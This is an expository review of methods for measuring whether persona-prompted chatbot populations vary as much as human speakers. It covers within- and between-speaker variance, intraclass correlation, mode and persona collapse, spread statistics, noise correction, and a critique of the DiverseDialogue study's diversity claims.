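# Measuring whether prompted chatbots vary as much as human speakers

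## Variation within and between speakers

A simulated population is a set of artificial speakers that researchers create with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to represent a group of real people. The speakers differ only in the text that tells the model whom to speak as. Researchers interview them or have them hold conversations, and use the results in place of data from human participants. Judging whether such a population varies as people do requires separating the differences between speakers from the differences within each speaker across occasions.

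### From one model to many speakers

A language model gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely and "bananas" unlikely after "Can you come", while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". To write a reply, the program repeatedly draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, so the same starting text can lead to different replies.

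That starting text is the prompt. A persona prompt describes the person the model is to speak as. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used a single sentence with blanks for race, gender, home town, state, age and occupation, and filled the blanks at random. For one experiment they made 150 such contexts and counted each as a subject. The model is the same for every subject, so apart from chance, the simulated speakers can differ only because of a few words of description.

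Such populations can be used to test chatbots. Conversations between people and a chatbot are expensive to collect, so developers use a second model, a user simulator, in place of the person. A single simulated user exposes the chatbot to very little of what real users do. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiverseDialogue* that a tutoring bot must also cope with bored or hostile students. They built their simulated users from the age, sex, mood and topics of people in recorded conversations. Survey researchers also use simulated respondents to try out question wordings before paying for fieldwork, and companies now sell such respondents for market research.

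Most uses of simulated speakers require more than a correct average. If simulated students are as patient as real students on average, but all equally patient, the tutoring bot never encounters a student who gives up after one hint. The same problem appears in surveys. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correlated 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile. The real participants' own answers correlated only 0.44 with that average, so the model's answers were more typical of each profile than those of the people who had it. The model's answers correlated 0.26 with those of the particular person behind each profile.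 Such respondents may be useful for comparing broad segments of a population, but they are a poor guide to differences within a segment.

### Three kinds of variety

People who call generated text "diverse" may mean any of three things.

One kind of variation is word variety within a single text. *Real-Life Language Use Across Different Interlocutors* (Luo, Robbins and colleagues, 2019) measured it with entropy, a score that falls as words repeat. On this scale, "I like apple and orange" scores 5.03 and "I like apple and apple" scores 3.29.

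A single speaker's language also varies over time. Luo and her co-workers had 104 American adults, from couples in which one partner had breast cancer, wear a recorder over a weekend. It captured 50 seconds of sound every nine minutes. The same people used fewer different words with children and friends than with their spouse, and simpler grammar with children and strangers. Language also varies with mood. A student who writes to a professor in a panic one week may write with excitement the next.

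Speakers also differ from one another in stable ways, which remain after averaging over the occasions on which each person speaks. Some people, for example, talk at length wherever they are.

None of these kinds of variation guarantees the others. If a thousand simulated speakers all used the same rich vocabulary in every reply, they would score very well on word variety within a text without differing from one another in vocabulary. Replies could also range from curt to chatty without any speaker being consistently curt.

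### Dividing the variance

Take one measurable trait, say the number of words in a conversational turn. Its variance is the average squared distance of the turns from the overall mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of that. The distance of any turn from the overall mean has two parts: the distance of the speaker's own average from the overall mean, and the distance of the turn from the speaker's average. When one squares the sum and averages over all turns, the cross term vanishes, because each speaker's turns lie as far above that speaker's average as below it. What remains is the law of total variance:

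total variance = between-speaker variance + within-speaker variance

If Y is the trait, S is the speaker and E denotes an average, then Var(Y) = Var(E(Y | S)) + E(Var(Y | S)).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-speaker share of the total:

ICC = between-speaker variance / (between-speaker variance + within-speaker variance)

The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between the lengths of two turns picked at random from the same speaker, hence the name. When it is near 1, a listener can judge almost perfectly from a single turn how long the speaker's turns usually are, but when it is near 0, a single turn is almost no help.

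Now suppose, with invented numbers, that human turns and simulated turns both average 20 words and have these variances:

| | Human speakers | Simulated speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Between-speaker variance | 16 | 1 |
| Within-speaker variance | 9 | 24 |
| Total variance | 25 | 25 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Expected variance of speaker averages, three turns each | 19 | 9 |

When all the turns are pooled, the human and simulated speakers have the same mean turn length and the same standard deviation, 5 words. But differences between speakers account for 64% of the variance among the humans and only 4% among the simulated speakers, whose turn lengths vary mostly from one turn to the next. If speakers' averages follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the humans have a usual turn length between 16 and 24 words, compared with 19 to 21 for the simulated speakers.

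The variance of speakers' averages overstates the between-speaker variance, as the last row of the table shows. An average over a few turns still includes some turn-to-turn noise, which adds the within-speaker variance divided by the number of turns. With three turns each, the simulated averages have a variance of 1 + 24/3 = 9, nine times the true between-speaker variance. With one turn each, the two groups cannot be told apart.

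The standard correction comes from the analysis of variance. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive it from a model in which each measurement is the sum of the population mean, a stable deviation for the subject, and independent noise. With k measurements per subject, the mean square between subjects (MSB) estimates k times the between-speaker variance plus the within-speaker variance. The mean square within subjects (MSW) estimates the within-speaker variance alone. The ICC estimate is therefore (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW). For the simulated speakers above, the expected values of MSB and MSW are 27 and 24, which gives 3/75, or 0.04. The formula needs at least two measurements per speaker and assumes that they don't shift systematically from the first to the second. That assumption can fail in conversation, since people may open with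 short greetings and talk longer later.

Because the ICC is a ratio, it does not measure the amount of variation. Suchecki and Florès put the same 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times under each of 1,000 persona prompts. The mean ICC was 0.825, so the simulated respondents were highly consistent, but total variance was only 0.616 of the human figure. On political interest, the ICC was 0.645, almost exactly the invented human value in the table, while total variance was about an eighth of that among real respondents. In the main sample, the model had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of the personas. A comparison with people therefore has to report the within-speaker and between-speaker variances as well as the ICC.

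Within-speaker variance in people comes from changes in mood, topic and listener, whereas in a simulated speaker with a fixed prompt it comes only from random sampling. In the repeated calls to GPT-5-mini, this sampling variance equalled 12% of the human variance that the profiles left unexplained, so repeating the calls does not supply the missing variation between individuals.

A high ICC is not always more humanlike, either. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected three posts in different forums from each of 1,667 Reddit users and scored every post on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. About 26% of the variance lay between persons and the rest within them. The exact split is uncertain because a language model filled in the questionnaires as if it had written the post, measurement error counts as within-person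 variance, and the two scoring methods barely agreed on individual scales (mean correlation 0.06). Harry and colleagues argue that random error alone would not produce such similar ICCs across scales and methods. A consistent bias in the scoring model might, however. Word counts from recorded speech also vary more within persons than between them. *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* reports between-person shares of 0.14 to 0.32 for four word categories in 744 speech samples from patients with depression. Those patients were undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, which may have made their moods, and so their speech, less steady than usual.

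Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas and computed the ICC over seven features of the language. The ICC ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, to 0.51 for the small general model Qwen3-4B, whose introductions were consistent but followed a rigid template. They treat the low value as a failure: "Variety without a self is not a population." That is plausible, since a person introducing herself three times would probably repeat a good deal. But they had no human self-introductions for comparison, and 0.17 lies inside the range for the patients' speech.

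Murthy and colleagues had human data for the same task. In an earlier experiment, people twice chose, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with a word such as "chalk". A person's two choices were generally closer together than the choices of two different people, a sign that members of the population really differ. The researchers asked open models with about 7 billion parameters for colours, using persona prompts and other manipulations meant to add variety. No model matched the human gap between individual and population variability.

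### Mode collapse, homogenization and persona collapse

Three terms for lost variety are in common use, and writers do not always keep them apart.

Mode collapse occurs when a generator concentrates on a few typical outputs even though many would be suitable. It can happen under a single prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model (one given extra training in following requests) was asked 200 times to pick one of two outcomes and picked the same one every time. When asked once to describe the distribution, the same model correctly put it at 70% to 30%.

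Persona collapse is the loss of differences among speakers who were given different persona prompts. Xiao and colleagues, who define the term, distinguish it from mode collapse because the differences disappear even though the model receives many descriptions that should lead to different behaviour. In one of their examples, two personas that differ in many respects give the same neutral rating to a socially sensitive question.

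Mode collapse under a fixed persona prompt reduces the variance within each speaker, and persona collapse reduces the variance between speakers. Either can happen without the other. The simulated speakers in the table show only persona collapse, because their turns vary a great deal but little of that variation is between speakers. If each simulated speaker instead kept repeating one answer of its own, and those answers were spread out as human answers are, there would be only mode collapse.

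Homogenization, the broadest of the terms, means that outputs grow alike across prompts, speakers or models. One form is persona collapse. Another occurs when different companies' models converge on the same reply, which cannot be detected by analyzing a population built from a single model.

### The first simulated samples

Silicon sampling and the first strong warning against it both date from models that are now obsolete. Argyle and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, using GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They turned the survey profiles of real Americans into short first-person backstories and had the model complete a sentence about how each person had voted. On average, GPT-3 gave a 0.391 probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 0.404 among the survey's respondents. For Donald Trump in 2020, the figures were 0.472 and 0.412. GPT-3's predicted vote matched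 the respondent's in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the election. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans, whose party was in the backstory, and fell to 53% for independents in 2020. Much of the variation among the simulated voters therefore came from a party label that nearly determined the answer. Argyle and colleagues expected the model to match group distributions and said they did not expect it to reproduce individuals.

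A year later Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies on a successor, GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs each. They could not analyse six of the studies as planned because the model gave the same answer to a central question in nearly every run, which they called the "correct answer" effect. When they asked the model about its politics, its answer was conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when they reversed the order of the options, it was liberal in 99.3%. Among human participants in the same study, 38% were liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

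Those runs had no persona prompts, so the uniformity was mode collapse. Adding descriptions of different people did not cure it on the one question Park and his co-authors tested, whether it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. They gave the model random combinations of demographic details, and all 982 runs still answered no, whereas 17% of human participants had said yes. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) still found meaningful divergence between simulated and human samples with a newer model, GPT 5.4.

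## Measuring the spread of one trait

Survey answers are numbers, or choices that convert easily into numbers, but researchers need a tool to turn conversation into scores. They have to score each speaker's words before they can compare how much two groups vary in formality or emotional tone, and the tool's errors become part of the measured spread.

### From words to a score

Counts are the simplest scores. Counting the words per turn takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on what the researcher treats as a turn. *The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,656 recorded video conversations between strangers in the United States and reports that the results depended heavily on how the software split the transcripts into turns. If a listener's "mm-hm" ends the speaker's turn, one long story becomes several short turns. Two chatbots that exchange whole messages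 never interrupt each other, so this rule shortens turns only in the human data.

Word-list tools count words of a certain kind. The best known is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), whose dictionaries assign words to psychological and grammatical categories. "Cried", for example, counts towards sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past focus. A speaker's score on a category is the percentage of their words that belong to it. Lin and colleagues used the category "affective processes" to measure emotion in simulated conversations. Because the program only counts words, "I'm not sad" raises the sadness score.

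DLATK (Differential Language Analysis Toolkit), a free software package, can also apply lists in which every word has a numerical weight. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, derived such weights from Facebook, blog and Twitter users who had given their age or gender. The estimate for age is

estimated age = constant + sum over words of (weight of the word × its share of the person's words)

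The gender formula has the same form, and a result of zero or more counts as female. On 1,000 Facebook users whose posts were not used to set the weights, estimated age correlated 0.831 with stated age and was off by 3.4 years on average. The gender estimate was right for 91.9% of users, compared with 61.7% for guessing "female" every time.

Trained style classifiers are neural networks that learn from texts people have labelled, for example as formal or informal. Lin and colleagues used one called StyLEx to measure formality. Such classifiers can respond to whole sentences as well as single words, but their scores usually run from 0 to 1, which limits the spread when the mean is near either end. If the mean is m, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)). This limit is 0.50 for a mean of 0.54 but only 0.14 for a mean of 0.98. A population of very formal speakers will therefore look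 uniform on this scale, even if a listener could easily tell them apart. For a score with only two values, such as estimated gender, the mean determines the standard deviation.

### Social media tools applied to speech and generated text

The reported accuracies hold for Facebook posts. When Sap and colleagues applied weights learned only from Facebook to blogs, the correlation between predicted and actual age fell from 0.835 to 0.710, and accuracy for gender fell from 91.7% to 77.4%. The age predictions were off by 5.8 years on average, hardly better than the 6.1 years from guessing the average age for every blogger. Adding blogs to the training data reversed most of these losses, but the training data contained no speech.

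Lin and colleagues applied the lexica to the CANDOR transcripts. The participants were between 19 and 66 years old, but their estimated ages averaged 19.6 years, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Estimated gender averaged 0.89 on a scale where −1 is male and 1 is female, so the lexica classified about 94% of the speakers as female, while about 54% reported being female in the corpus's own survey. Words such as "yeah" and "like" are probably far more common in spoken small talk than in written posts, and nobody had fitted the lexica's weights to those spoken frequencies.

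An error of this kind can leave a comparison of spread unchanged. Taking ten years off everyone's estimated age doesn't change the standard deviation, and compressing the scale equally for both groups doesn't change the ratio of their standard deviations. But transcribed speech and generated text are different kinds of language, so the tool may compress the scale more for one than for the other. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), text from six language models often scored above 90 for nearly every emotion tested on LIWC's "Authentic" scale, which ends at 99, so those scores had little room to vary upwards.

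The spread of estimated ages also differs from the spread of real ages. Even on Facebook, a regression whose estimates correlate 0.83 with true age will typically produce estimates with only about 83% of the true standard deviation. People also don't always write as others expect. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), thousands of players of an online game guessed the age and gender of Twitter users. More than 10% of the users did not write in the way the players associated with their sex, and players often took older users for younger ones. It is safer to treat estimated age as a measure of roughly how old the language sounds, and to check that this holds for speech by testing it on human speakers of known age.

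### Statistics for spread

The most direct measure is the standard deviation of the simulated responses divided by that of the human responses. The simulated population varies too little if this ratio is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used it on digital twins, which are simulated respondents that are each given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, report a median ratio of 0.63 for that study, and 0.58, 0.49 and 0.99 for three other collections of surveys and experiments. The 0.99 comes from only four questions in an election survey.

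It is better to report the ratio for each trait separately, because a median can hide large differences between them. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) lists ratios for eleven ways of building twins from the same survey data. With one GPT-4.1 setup, the median was 0.493, yet almost a third of the questions had a ratio of 1 or more. Widening the spread of answers to every question would have made the results for those questions worse.

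Some studies instead report the absolute difference between the two standard deviations, divided by the human one, as Lin and colleagues do with their "error of dispersion". This measure doesn't show whether the chatbots vary more or less than the humans. The table compares three invented populations with humans whose turns average 20 words per speaker, with a standard deviation of 4. All distributions are bell curves.

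| Simulated population | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | Absolute error | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Too wide | 20 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Shifted | 22 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 |

The absolute error is the same for the population that is too narrow and the one that is too wide, so a researcher trying to reduce it would not know whether to add or remove variety.

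The last two columns compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which give the share of speakers at or below each value. It reflects differences in location, spread and shape, but it is rather insensitive to spread. Halving the standard deviation gives a distance of 0.16, which is less than the distance from moving every speaker up by two words. The distance is also 1 whenever two groups don't overlap, however far apart they are.

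The Wasserstein distance measures how far speakers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With two groups of equal size, one sorts both by the trait, pairs the speakers rank by rank and averages the gaps. The version in the table squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. For bell curves its square equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, which is why all three populations score 2. Shifting both groups to a mean of zero before computing it removes the effect of location. Even then the distance has no sign, so it needs the ratio beside it. (For whole texts, researchers compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text.)

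Levene's test checks whether the variances of two groups differ by more than chance would produce. It replaces each score with its absolute distance from the centre of its own group, then tests whether the average distance differs between groups. The Brown–Forsythe version uses the median as the centre, which makes it more reliable for lopsided data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) applied this version to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as the percentage of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features. About 250 people answered, as did 26 language models, each of which answered every question twenty times without a persona prompt. Spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered more tightly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a significant difference between the distributions on 23. Its distance statistic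 was 0.75 for the hourly attorney's fee for a charity, meaning that the share of answers at or below some dollar figure differed by 75 percentage points between people and models.

A significant result from Levene's test does not show how much the groups differ in spread or which one varies more. Significance also depends on sample size, so a trivial difference can be significant with thousands of speakers, while a large one may not be with twenty.

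A few extreme speakers can also dominate a standard deviation. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* trimmed outliers to limit this. Another option is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) reports it for LIWC's "Analytic" score in Walt Whitman's writing and in imitations by three models from 2024. The range was 32.7 for Whitman and between 14.0 and 25.1 for the models. Since every text there stands for the same writer, these figures describe variation within one speaker and don't show how much a population of speakers varies.

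None of these statistics measures whether the high and low answers come from the right simulated respondents. Shuffling the answers to a question among the respondents would leave every statistic above unchanged. Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 (training it further) on people's earlier answers raised the median spread from 63% to 93% of the human figure. But the model then captured less of what distinguished one person's answer to a particular question from another's, as its share of the variance around the question averages fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

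### Correcting for measurement noise

The turn-to-turn noise left in speakers' averages distorts the ratio of standard deviations when one group has more turns per speaker than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true variance between speakers is 4 in both groups, and that single turns vary around their speaker's average with a variance of 144. The researcher has 20 turns from each human and 64 from each simulated speaker, since generated turns are cheap. The expected variances of the speakers' averages are

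humans: 4 + 144/20 = 11.2

simulated speakers: 4 + 144/64 = 6.25

The two populations are equally varied, but the ratio of standard deviations is √(6.25/11.2), or 0.75, so the simulated population appears to have lost a quarter of its spread.

The noise in each observed variance is the within-speaker variance divided by the number of turns. Subtracting it gives corrected variances of 11.2 − 7.2 = 4 for the humans and 6.25 − 2.25 = 4 for the simulated speakers, a ratio of 1. If speakers differ in their number of turns, the noise is the within-speaker variance multiplied by the average of 1/(number of turns).

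Taking 20 turns from everyone would also give the right ratio here, but only because the noise per turn is the same in both groups. If the noise variance per turn were 36 instead of 144 for simulated speakers, their averages over 20 turns would have a variance of 5.8, and the uncorrected ratio would be 0.72.

Subtracting the noise variance makes the estimate less precise. With 100 human speakers, the observed variance of 11.2 has a standard error of about 1.6, which is 40% of the true value of 4. In a small sample, the corrected variance can be negative. The method also assumes that noise is independent from turn to turn. Somebody whose only recorded conversation is about a funeral may use sad words throughout, and the correction will treat that as a stable trait. Separating the effect of the topic from the speaker's trait requires several conversations per person. More than half of the CANDOR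 participants had more than one.

Survey answers also contain noise. Ahn and colleagues used data in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variance around the question averages, 61.2% was stable, and the rest changed between occasions. If simulated respondents reproduced every stable difference and added no noise, their standard deviation would be about 0.78 (√0.612) times the raw human standard deviation. The median ratio for the twins in that dataset was 0.58, so noise in the human answers does not explain the whole gap.

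### Controls

Human samples can differ from each other in spread, so a study needs a human-against-human baseline. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared its 102 participants with people from earlier studies on three creativity tests. As a group, the new participants gave slightly more varied answers on two tests and less varied answers on the third, and all three differences were statistically significant. A significant difference between people and simulated speakers could likewise reflect ordinary variation between samples. With only one human sample, a researcher can repeatedly split its speakers into random halves and see how much the ratio of the halves' spreads differs from 1.

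Another baseline is the model without any persona prompt. If every simulated speaker has the same prompt, the corrected variance between them should be about zero, and anything above that must come from the procedure. Peng and colleagues included this "empty persona". Its answers still had a correlation of 0.08 with individual people's answers, because some respondents saw different versions of a question. In dialogue, topics and conversation partners could create false differences between speakers in the same way. The baseline also shows how much a persona prompt changes the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from the empty persona's, but by 0.252 from the real people's.

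Any added text can change a model's replies, so persona prompts can be compared with recipe excerpts of the same length, a different one for each speaker. If the recipes widen the population as much as the personas do, the spread can't be attributed to the descriptions of people. Shuffling is a related control that tests whether predictions are specific to individuals. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the variance those predictions explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, which shows that the small amount of information in them was tied to the right individuals.

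Texts also need to be equally long. A word's share of 100 words varies much more than its share of 10,000, so speakers with little text appear more varied. Estimates from short texts are also less accurate. Sap and colleagues found that the correlation between estimated and stated age was 0.831 with all of a person's messages, 0.688 with 20 and 0.156 with one. The example command in DLATK's *Intro Prediction / Classification / Predictive Lexica* sets a minimum of 500 words per person. If simulated speakers are wordier than people, their texts will still be longer after the number of turns is matched, so the researcher should cut every speaker's text to the same number of words.

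Finally, the ratio needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by resampling speakers. The researcher draws speakers at random with replacement, keeps all of each speaker's turns, recomputes the corrected ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual turns would make the interval much too narrow, because it would treat 64 turns from one speaker as 64 independent observations of the population. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) avoids the same mistake by first averaging a model's repeated answers, because ten nearly identical answers are not ten independent observations. Speakers in conversation are not fully independent either, because partners adapt to each other. Where each person talks only once, resampling whole conversations accounts for this. But the CANDOR corpus has 1,456 people in 1,656 two-person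 conversations, so many of them appear repeatedly with different partners.

### An early test with pronouns

In *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison of human and simulated variance in a language experiment. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has retired the model they used, text-davinci-003. They repeated experiments in which people interpret stories such as "Ada talked with Eva. She…" after hearing many stories where the pronoun clearly refers to, for example, the previous sentence's subject. To simulate different participants, they gave each run its own temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. For the first experiment, they also tried persona prompts with a title, a name and a country.

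| Experiment and source of variety | Human variance | Simulated variance | Ratio of standard deviations | Levene's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, temperature | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.66 | p = .049 |
| 1a, persona prompts | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.56 | p = .007 |
| 2a, temperature | 0.034 | 0.043 | 1.12 | not significant |
| 2b, temperature | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.63 | p < .001 |

The simulated participants varied less than people in two of the three experiments. In the other, experiment 2a, which used verbs of giving and receiving, they varied slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The persona prompts produced no more variety than the temperature settings did.

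The samples were small, with 24 simulated participants in experiments 1a and 2a and 60 in 2b. From their size, the variances seem to describe each participant's share of one kind of answer over the 12 ambiguous stories. If so, chance in the individual yes-or-no answers could contribute up to 0.25/12, or 0.021, which is enough to account for all the variance under the persona prompts. In experiment 2b, the model also took the pronoun to mean the recipient every time the question asked about the recipient, which left little room for variance. Lam and colleagues conceded that they had not designed their prompts well to bring out different linguistic backgrounds. Their example describes a Mr. Smith, a native English speaker living in England.

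## An experiment matching simulated speakers to recorded conversations

The 2024 study DiverseDialogue, by Lin and colleagues, compared human and simulated variety in free conversation, where speakers can differ in far more ways than when they interpret a pronoun in a short story. They took recordings of strangers getting to know each other, built a persona prompt for each speaker from that person's survey answers, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, hold conversations in their place. They presented the study at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 with the same model and headline figure. They concluded that such prompts bring the diversity of chatbots into line with that of a real population. The prompts did move every reported average towards the human one. But without them the chatbots varied more than the human speakers on the measured traits, and some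 of the closest matches were on scores that reveal little about the speaker.

### The recorded conversations

The human reference is the CANDOR corpus of video calls, which Reece and colleagues collected between January and November 2020. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and paid them about $15 each. A program paired participants based only on when they were free. The researchers told them to talk about whatever they liked for at least 25 minutes, as if they had just met at a social event. The average call lasted 31 minutes.

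*Advancing an Interdisciplinary Science of Conversation* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2022) lists 782 women, 610 men and 64 people who gave another answer or none among the CANDOR participants. About 63% were 35 or younger, and only 6% were 55 or older. About 15,000 people completed the first survey, but only about 3,500 recorded a call that the software could process. Participants also had to agree twice to a recorded conversation with a stranger, which probably screened out many shy or hostile people. A simulated population that matched CANDOR exactly would therefore contain few of the hostile students a tutoring bot has to handle.

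### From survey answers to prompts

Lin and colleagues used the 1,603 conversations that had no missing values. From the surveys they took each speaker's age, sex and "overall affect", a mood score from 1 to 9, which they turned into a phrase such as "moderately positive". Participants rated their mood before and after the call, and also rated in retrospect how they had felt during it. The name of the survey field suggests that "overall affect" is this last rating. If so, each simulated speaker's prompt included, from the outset, how the real speaker had felt during the conversation.

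GPT-4o mini identified each conversation's topic by summarizing turns 51 to 70 of the transcript in at most four words. Lin and colleagues skipped the first 50 turns because they were mostly greetings and questions such as whether the other person could hear. The transcripts followed Audiophile, the simplest of the corpus's rules for dividing speech into turns, which ends a turn as soon as the other person speaks. These turns last 2.2 seconds on average, so the 20 summarized turns cover about 45 seconds of a half-hour conversation.

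Next came a search for the best wording:

1. Start with the instruction that the human participants received.
2. Write candidate prompts that include the extracted features, and generate conversations with them.
3. Score the human and the generated conversations with the same tools.
4. Keep a candidate if its conversations come closer to the human ones, and use the results to write new candidates.
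5. Stop when no better prompt turns up.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the search with formality. They compared a prompt that did not mention style, one that asked for informal language, "the way people talk casually", and one that asked the model to talk like a normal person. Each produced 100 conversations of 64 turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human turns averaged 0.54, while the three prompts gave 0.98, 0.82 and 0.99, so the request for informal language won. (One caption attributes these scores to LIWC's category of informal words instead of StyLEx. In that case the request for informality would have made the chatbots less informal, so StyLEx is the more plausible source.)

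The comparison used only the mean, so a prompt that made every speaker equally casual could have scored better than one that reproduced the human range. Lin and colleagues also give no rule for choosing between prompts when, for example, one does better on age and another on affect.

The final system prompt gave the model a gender, age and mood, with instructions to talk in a way typical of such a person without mentioning these characteristics, use informal language and say at most one or two sentences per turn. The opening message repeated the instruction from the CANDOR study and suggested discussing the extracted topic if it suited the conversation. Only the gender, age, mood and topic varied in these texts. After the opening message, each chatbot's utterance served as the prompt for the other.

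### Three measures of error

Each simulated speaker has a human counterpart, whose survey answers went into the prompt. For a trait with a single score, such as estimated age, Lin and colleagues compute:

average error = the mean over all pairs of |human score − simulated score| / |human score|

error of average = |human mean − simulated mean| / |human mean|

error of dispersion = |simulated standard deviation − human standard deviation| / human standard deviation

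Only the average error depends on which simulated speaker belongs to which person.

For topics, each speaker has 2,000 scores instead of one. Each score reflects how much the speaker's words belong to a particular topic, which is a group of words that tend to occur together in Facebook posts. The formulas stay the same, except that the length of a vector replaces the absolute value and a covariance matrix replaces the standard deviation. The covariance matrix is a table of how much each topic varies and how much each pair of topics rises and falls together.

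### The results and the headline figures

The table compares the human averages with those of GPT-4o mini under "no prompts" and under the final prompt.

| Trait | Human mean | No prompts | Final prompt | Error of average | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 6.66 | 455.46 | 16.16 | 67.39 → 1.43 | 98% |
| Formality | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 → 0.52 | 40% |
| Estimated age | 19.62 | 30.70 | 28.36 | 0.56 → 0.45 | 20% |
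| Estimated gender (male −1, female 1) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.02 | 98% |
| Affect (share of emotion words) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.06 → 0.45 | 58% |
| Topic | 2,000 scores | 2,000 scores | 2,000 scores | 1.23 → 1.12 | 9% |

Lin and colleagues report that the error of average fell by a mean of 54% across the six traits. The reductions, listed in the last column, range from 9% to 98%, and only the one for affect is close to 54%. Length and formality depend mainly on instructions that were the same for every speaker. For the other four traits, which the individual fields were meant to change, the mean reduction is 46%.

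Even after the error fell by 98%, chatbot turns were 2.4 times as long as human ones, down from 68 times without prompting. This result depends on what counts as a turn. Reece and colleagues also tried a rule called Cliffhanger, which lets speakers finish their sentence before a new turn begins. Under that rule, human turns average 17.81 words, so the chatbots' 16.16-word turns would be about 9% too short.

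The results for spread cover only four traits:

| Trait | Human standard deviation | No prompts | Final prompt | Error of dispersion | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated age | 4.00 | 5.14 | 3.91 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 93% |
| Estimated gender | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.21 → 0.07 | 94% |
| Affect | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.41 → 0.21 | 85% |
| Topic | matrix | matrix | matrix | 1.10 → 1.06 | 4% |

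The mean fall is 69%, which Lin and colleagues round to 70%. Three of the traits improved a lot, but topic hardly improved.

The experiment's comparison of spread excludes length and formality, on the grounds that all the speakers had the same style instructions, which could not make them differ. But a uniform instruction can remove differences. For example, a limit of two sentences per turn prevents any speaker from telling a long story, however talkative the person behind the prompt was. Words per turn is the only trait here that can be measured without a lexicon or classifier, so it would have given the most trustworthy comparison of spread.

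### A population that became narrower

In the 2024 abstract, Lin and colleagues describe their method as "increasing" the chatbots' "linguistic diversity", but it reduced diversity in the three traits with a standard deviation. Without prompts, the chatbots' estimated ages had a spread 29% wider than the human spread, and their spreads for gender and affect were also too wide. With prompts, the age spread was 2% narrower than the human spread. These results better fit the claim in the NeurIPS abstract that the method makes the chatbots more humanlike in their linguistic diversity.

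Speakers with no persona varied more than people did, even though they all had the same instructions. Their differences came from chance and from the course of the conversation. Chance can have large effects over 64 turns, since each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next. If one conversation settles on hiking and another on careers, their speakers will get different scores from the lexica, but these differences may reflect the topic rather than stable traits of the speakers. Lin and colleagues report no repeated conversations, which would show how much of the variation was stable.

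Differences in the amount of text further complicate the comparison. If each speaker took half of the 64 turns, the unprompted speakers produced about 14,600 words each and the prompted ones about 520. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, give averages of about 2,500 words for CANDOR speakers. Noise from short texts therefore probably widened the prompted speakers' distribution more than the human one. The prompted speakers may well have been more uniform than the human speakers, even though the standard deviations were nearly equal (3.91 and 4.00). Short texts can't explain the excess spread among the unprompted speakers, whose texts were the longest.

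The result for gender adds nothing about spread, because the mean of a two-valued score determines its standard deviation. For scores of 1 and −1, the relation is:

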